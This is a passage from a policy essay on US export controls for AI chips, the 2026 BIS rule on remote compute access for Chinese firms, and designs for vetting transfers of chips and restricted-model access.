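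The exemption also covers transfers inside the UAE, so the list creates a small secondary market. If G42 had chips but no electricity to run them, it could transfer them to a local Microsoft subsidiary without applying for a licence, as long as both companies kept to the terms of their entries. It could not transfer them to an Emirati start-up that BIS had not approved.

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list. Companies on the list also remain subject to separate US controls on how anyone uses the chips. Since November, these controls have covered renting the chips to Chinese companies.

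### Renting chips to companies that may not buy them

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no chips, software or technology. Renting kept the chips in use, but it also gave access to companies that were barred from buying them.

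BIS published a rule on 19 November 2026 that it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

The rule measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million TPP. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.

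The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre with 5,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without a licence, but not 800. Moving the extra 100 to a second site would not remove the need for a licence if the two sites shared their work, because the rule counts linked data centres together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. A Biden-era rule that BIS never enforced would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

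The rule also covers indirect use. A supplier may need a licence if a data centre's customer is, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that suppliers must find out how the data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

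These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips and requires a licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for American operators abroad. There is an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

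Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. BIS will decide case by case. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define a significant volume, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it has sent and to whom.

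The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered chips exported for a Chinese company that rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. The rule did not expressly mention renting, but BIS wants companies that broke it to report themselves.

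Nvidia seems to have had a similar limit in mind. Earlier in November it told data centres that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Any data centre with more than about 1,500 H100s could meet that condition and still exceed the new threshold.

### Spare capacity in Asia

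Within days, Asian data centres were trying to sell spare computing time to American customers. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Ronit Jain, chief executive of the start-up Liquid Compute, said that operators in Singapore, Taiwan and elsewhere had excess capacity because they had counted on Tencent and other Chinese customers. On Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

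The rule probably caused only part of that fall. Jain said prices had begun to drop in October, before BIS released the rule, and Nvidia's instructions to data centres may have contributed. Liquid Compute is also building an exchange for computing capacity, so it benefits when people talk about surpluses and changing prices. The article gives no number of idle chips and names no operator that has found an American customer. There was hardly a glut, since a B300 at $7.19 still cost 58% more to rent than it had a year earlier.

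An operator in this position has good reason to find a new customer fast. It loses about $5.2 million in rent if 1,000 B300s sit idle for 30 days, but less than $0.4 million if it rents them out at the new price instead of October's. The machines already have power and staff, so a new customer can start quickly, whereas the H200s in Hong Kong need Beijing's permission before they can reach a mainland data centre.

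However, an operator that has applied for a licence to keep its Chinese customers may not want to sign a three-year contract with somebody else. It might leave some chips idle until BIS decides, or rent them out by the week at a lower price. A fast decision would therefore bring idle chips back into use sooner, even if BIS refused the licence.

### How companies ration restricted models

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An approved customer presumably gets help that Fable's safeguards would block, so Anthropic needs to know who the customer is and what it does.

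OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at first because the government asked it to, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Such early access loses most of its value when the developer releases the model more widely. A customer that never uses it wastes a head start of weeks or months, but cannot keep others out for long.

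A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the framework does not cover which customers may use a model after release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare article argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

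A use requirement for customers would have to leave out those 19 days, much as the airport rule excuses airlines when an airport closes.

### When unused model access costs others anything

An unused model-access licence normally takes nothing from other customers. The developer has spent some effort vetting the holder, but closing the account would not recover it.

An unused licence keeps somebody out if the developer caps the number of customers. If the cap is 50, ten customers never use their licences and 30 qualified applicants are waiting, the developer could admit ten of the applicants at no extra risk. It might have set the cap because it can watch only 50 customers closely, but inactive customers need very little watching.

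Reserved computing capacity is the other exception. A developer might set aside 16 chips for each of its 50 customers so that the model always responds quickly. The ten inactive customers would leave 160 chips idle, worth about $350,000 a month at $3 per chip per hour. The developer could lend those chips to other jobs and take them back when a customer returned, which would avoid most of the loss without taking away anyone's licence. Google already does this with its own reserves.

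Unused access can also harm people who would never hold a licence themselves. A software company might obtain a restricted model to find flaws in its own products and then never use it, leaving its users exposed to those flaws. Giving its place to another company would not fix those products, so the model's developer would do better to ask why the company had not started and offer help.

Closing inactive accounts can also improve security, because a stolen login may go unnoticed if the customer has forgotten the account. When an account is in regular use, staff may notice work they do not recognise.

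### Rules against passing on access

Developers generally forbid customers to transfer access on their own. OpenAI's terms of use bar customers from sharing account credentials or making an account available to anyone else. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit resale without its express approval. These rules cover ordinary accounts as well as restricted ones. They also serve a commercial purpose, since a company reselling cheap access would compete with the developer.

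Some resale happens anyway. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that commercial services were reselling access to Claude at scale, and that Chinese AI laboratories had used them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these laboratories were buying access they could not get directly, and the resale had little to do with idle accounts. Letting honest customers sell unused access would not have reduced that demand and would have made improper sales harder to spot.

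A customer with access to a restricted model can often share its benefits without sharing access. For instance, a vetted security company could use the model to examine a hospital's software and give the hospital a list of flaws to fix. The company would decide what to ask the model and what to pass on. This is much like renting out computing time instead of selling the chips, except that the company's staff do the work and can refuse a suspicious request.

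### Four ways to combine transfer with vetting

| Design | Example | When someone checks the new user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved list of buyers | Advanced chips in the UAE | Before any sale | Few buyers, and the checks go out of date |
| Approval of each sale | Ordinary US export licences | During the sale | Chips may stand idle while officials decide |
| Return to the issuer | Unused hours at NERSC | When the issuer awards the licence again | The holder gains little by returning it |
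| Leasing, with the first holder still liable | Rented compute under the US rules for China | Before and during the lease | The holder may check carelessly |

A list of pre-vetted buyers makes each sale fast, but it requires vetting companies that may never buy anything. If each check costs $50,000 and 100 companies want to be on the list, the checks cost $5 million. Checking only actual buyers is much cheaper, but the delay can be expensive. If 1,000 chips stand idle for 60 days while officials decide, their owner loses about $4.3 million in rent at $3 per chip per hour. In that case, the list is cheaper from the second sale onwards. If the seller can keep using its chips until the sale goes through, waiting costs little, and checking each buyer is cheaper unless there are more than 100 sales.

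The companies on a short list may also be unsuitable buyers. All eight American companies on the UAE list are large, and several would be competitors of a smaller company that wanted to sell its chips. They could offer a low price, knowing that the seller had few alternatives. Longer lists increase competition among buyers but take more work to keep up to date, because an approved company's owners or customers can change.

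The United States has tried to build a wider system of this kind. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres get approval in advance. Later regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, would have let certain approved companies move chips between countries after giving 60 days' notice, for example from a site with no electricity to one with power to spare. Companies from the United States and its close allies could have kept no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries. BIS removed the scheme in November 2026 without having enforced the broader framework around it, so there is no record of how well these transfers would have worked.

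A regulator has the most control when it approves each sale. It can compare the buyer with the present holder, attach new conditions and consider anything that has happened since the first award. That control is worth a delay when one sale could move a large part of a country's compute to a company that officials know little about. Case-by-case approval makes less sense when a developer wants to lend 200 chips to a university for a month.

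Returning a licence to the issuer works best for restricted models, because the developer can close one account and open another on the same day, with no hardware to move. Chips are harder to reallocate this way, because the issuer would have to buy them back or find them a new owner. The holder also needs a reason to return the licence, such as an annual charge it would no longer owe. After a return, the issuer does not have to give the next licence to the highest bidder, so a vetted company with little cash still has a chance.

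Leasing with continued liability makes the first holder responsible for its customers. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 exports requires Chinese buyers to screen their remote users for this reason. An operator usually knows more about its customers than officials do and can approve them faster, but it also profits from approving them.

If an operator can earn R from an unsuitable customer, and there is a chance q that the government will catch it and impose a penalty F, the operator makes money by accepting the customer whenever

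R > qF.

With R at $5 million and q at 10%, the penalty has to be at least $50 million to deter the operator. A small company with assets of $20 million could not pay that, so the penalty would not deter it. The government could require a bond, inspect small operators more often or cut off their supply of chips. BIS threatens to cut off supply when it warns of future export restrictions for data centres that ignore the November rule.

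A severe penalty can also leave chips idle, because an operator may turn away any customer whose ownership is hard to establish. Jain said the market was already assuming that Chinese companies would lose all access to Nvidia's chips through cloud companies, although the rule allows small amounts and lets operators apply to provide more.

Liability is also better suited to chips than to restricted models. If an operator finds that it has rented chips to the wrong company, it can stop the work within minutes, and the company may lose a half-finished training run. But if someone has already used a model to find a way into a hospital's computers, closing the account does not erase what they learned. A penalty might make the next customer more careful, but for the most dangerous uses, customers have to be vetted before they get access.

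### Discretion and delay

The main objection to vetted transfers is that they give officials a great deal of power over who can trade. UAE companies that want to join the list must ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy interests, and the company's track record and ability to comply. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the process as newly established but undefined. Such a process favours established companies with good lawyers and contacts in Washington.

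In the same rule, BIS says it intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati company that is not on the list. There may be sound security reasons for this, but other companies cannot tell what they would have to do to get the same treatment. This uncertainty discourages sales as well as applications, because a potential buyer will not spend months negotiating for chips if it has no idea whether officials will let it have them.

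BIS expects the UAE rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. Those figures exclude the time companies spend waiting for a decision. An application that held up 1,000 chips for one day would cost $72,000 in lost rent, at $3 per chip per hour.

Officials need some discretion, because a company can meet every published condition and still be a front for somebody else. But they could publish the ordinary conditions, give reasons when they refuse and keep only sensitive intelligence secret. They could also commit to a deadline. If the sale goes ahead automatically when they miss it, a short-staffed office may let through a dangerous buyer, whereas automatic refusal lets officials block a sale by doing nothing. A third option is to allow a short lease while the decision is pending, with the seller keeping the chips on its own premises and able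 to switch off the customer's access. That would work for a developer with spare machines, but not for one whose chips are in a warehouse because it has no electricity to run them.
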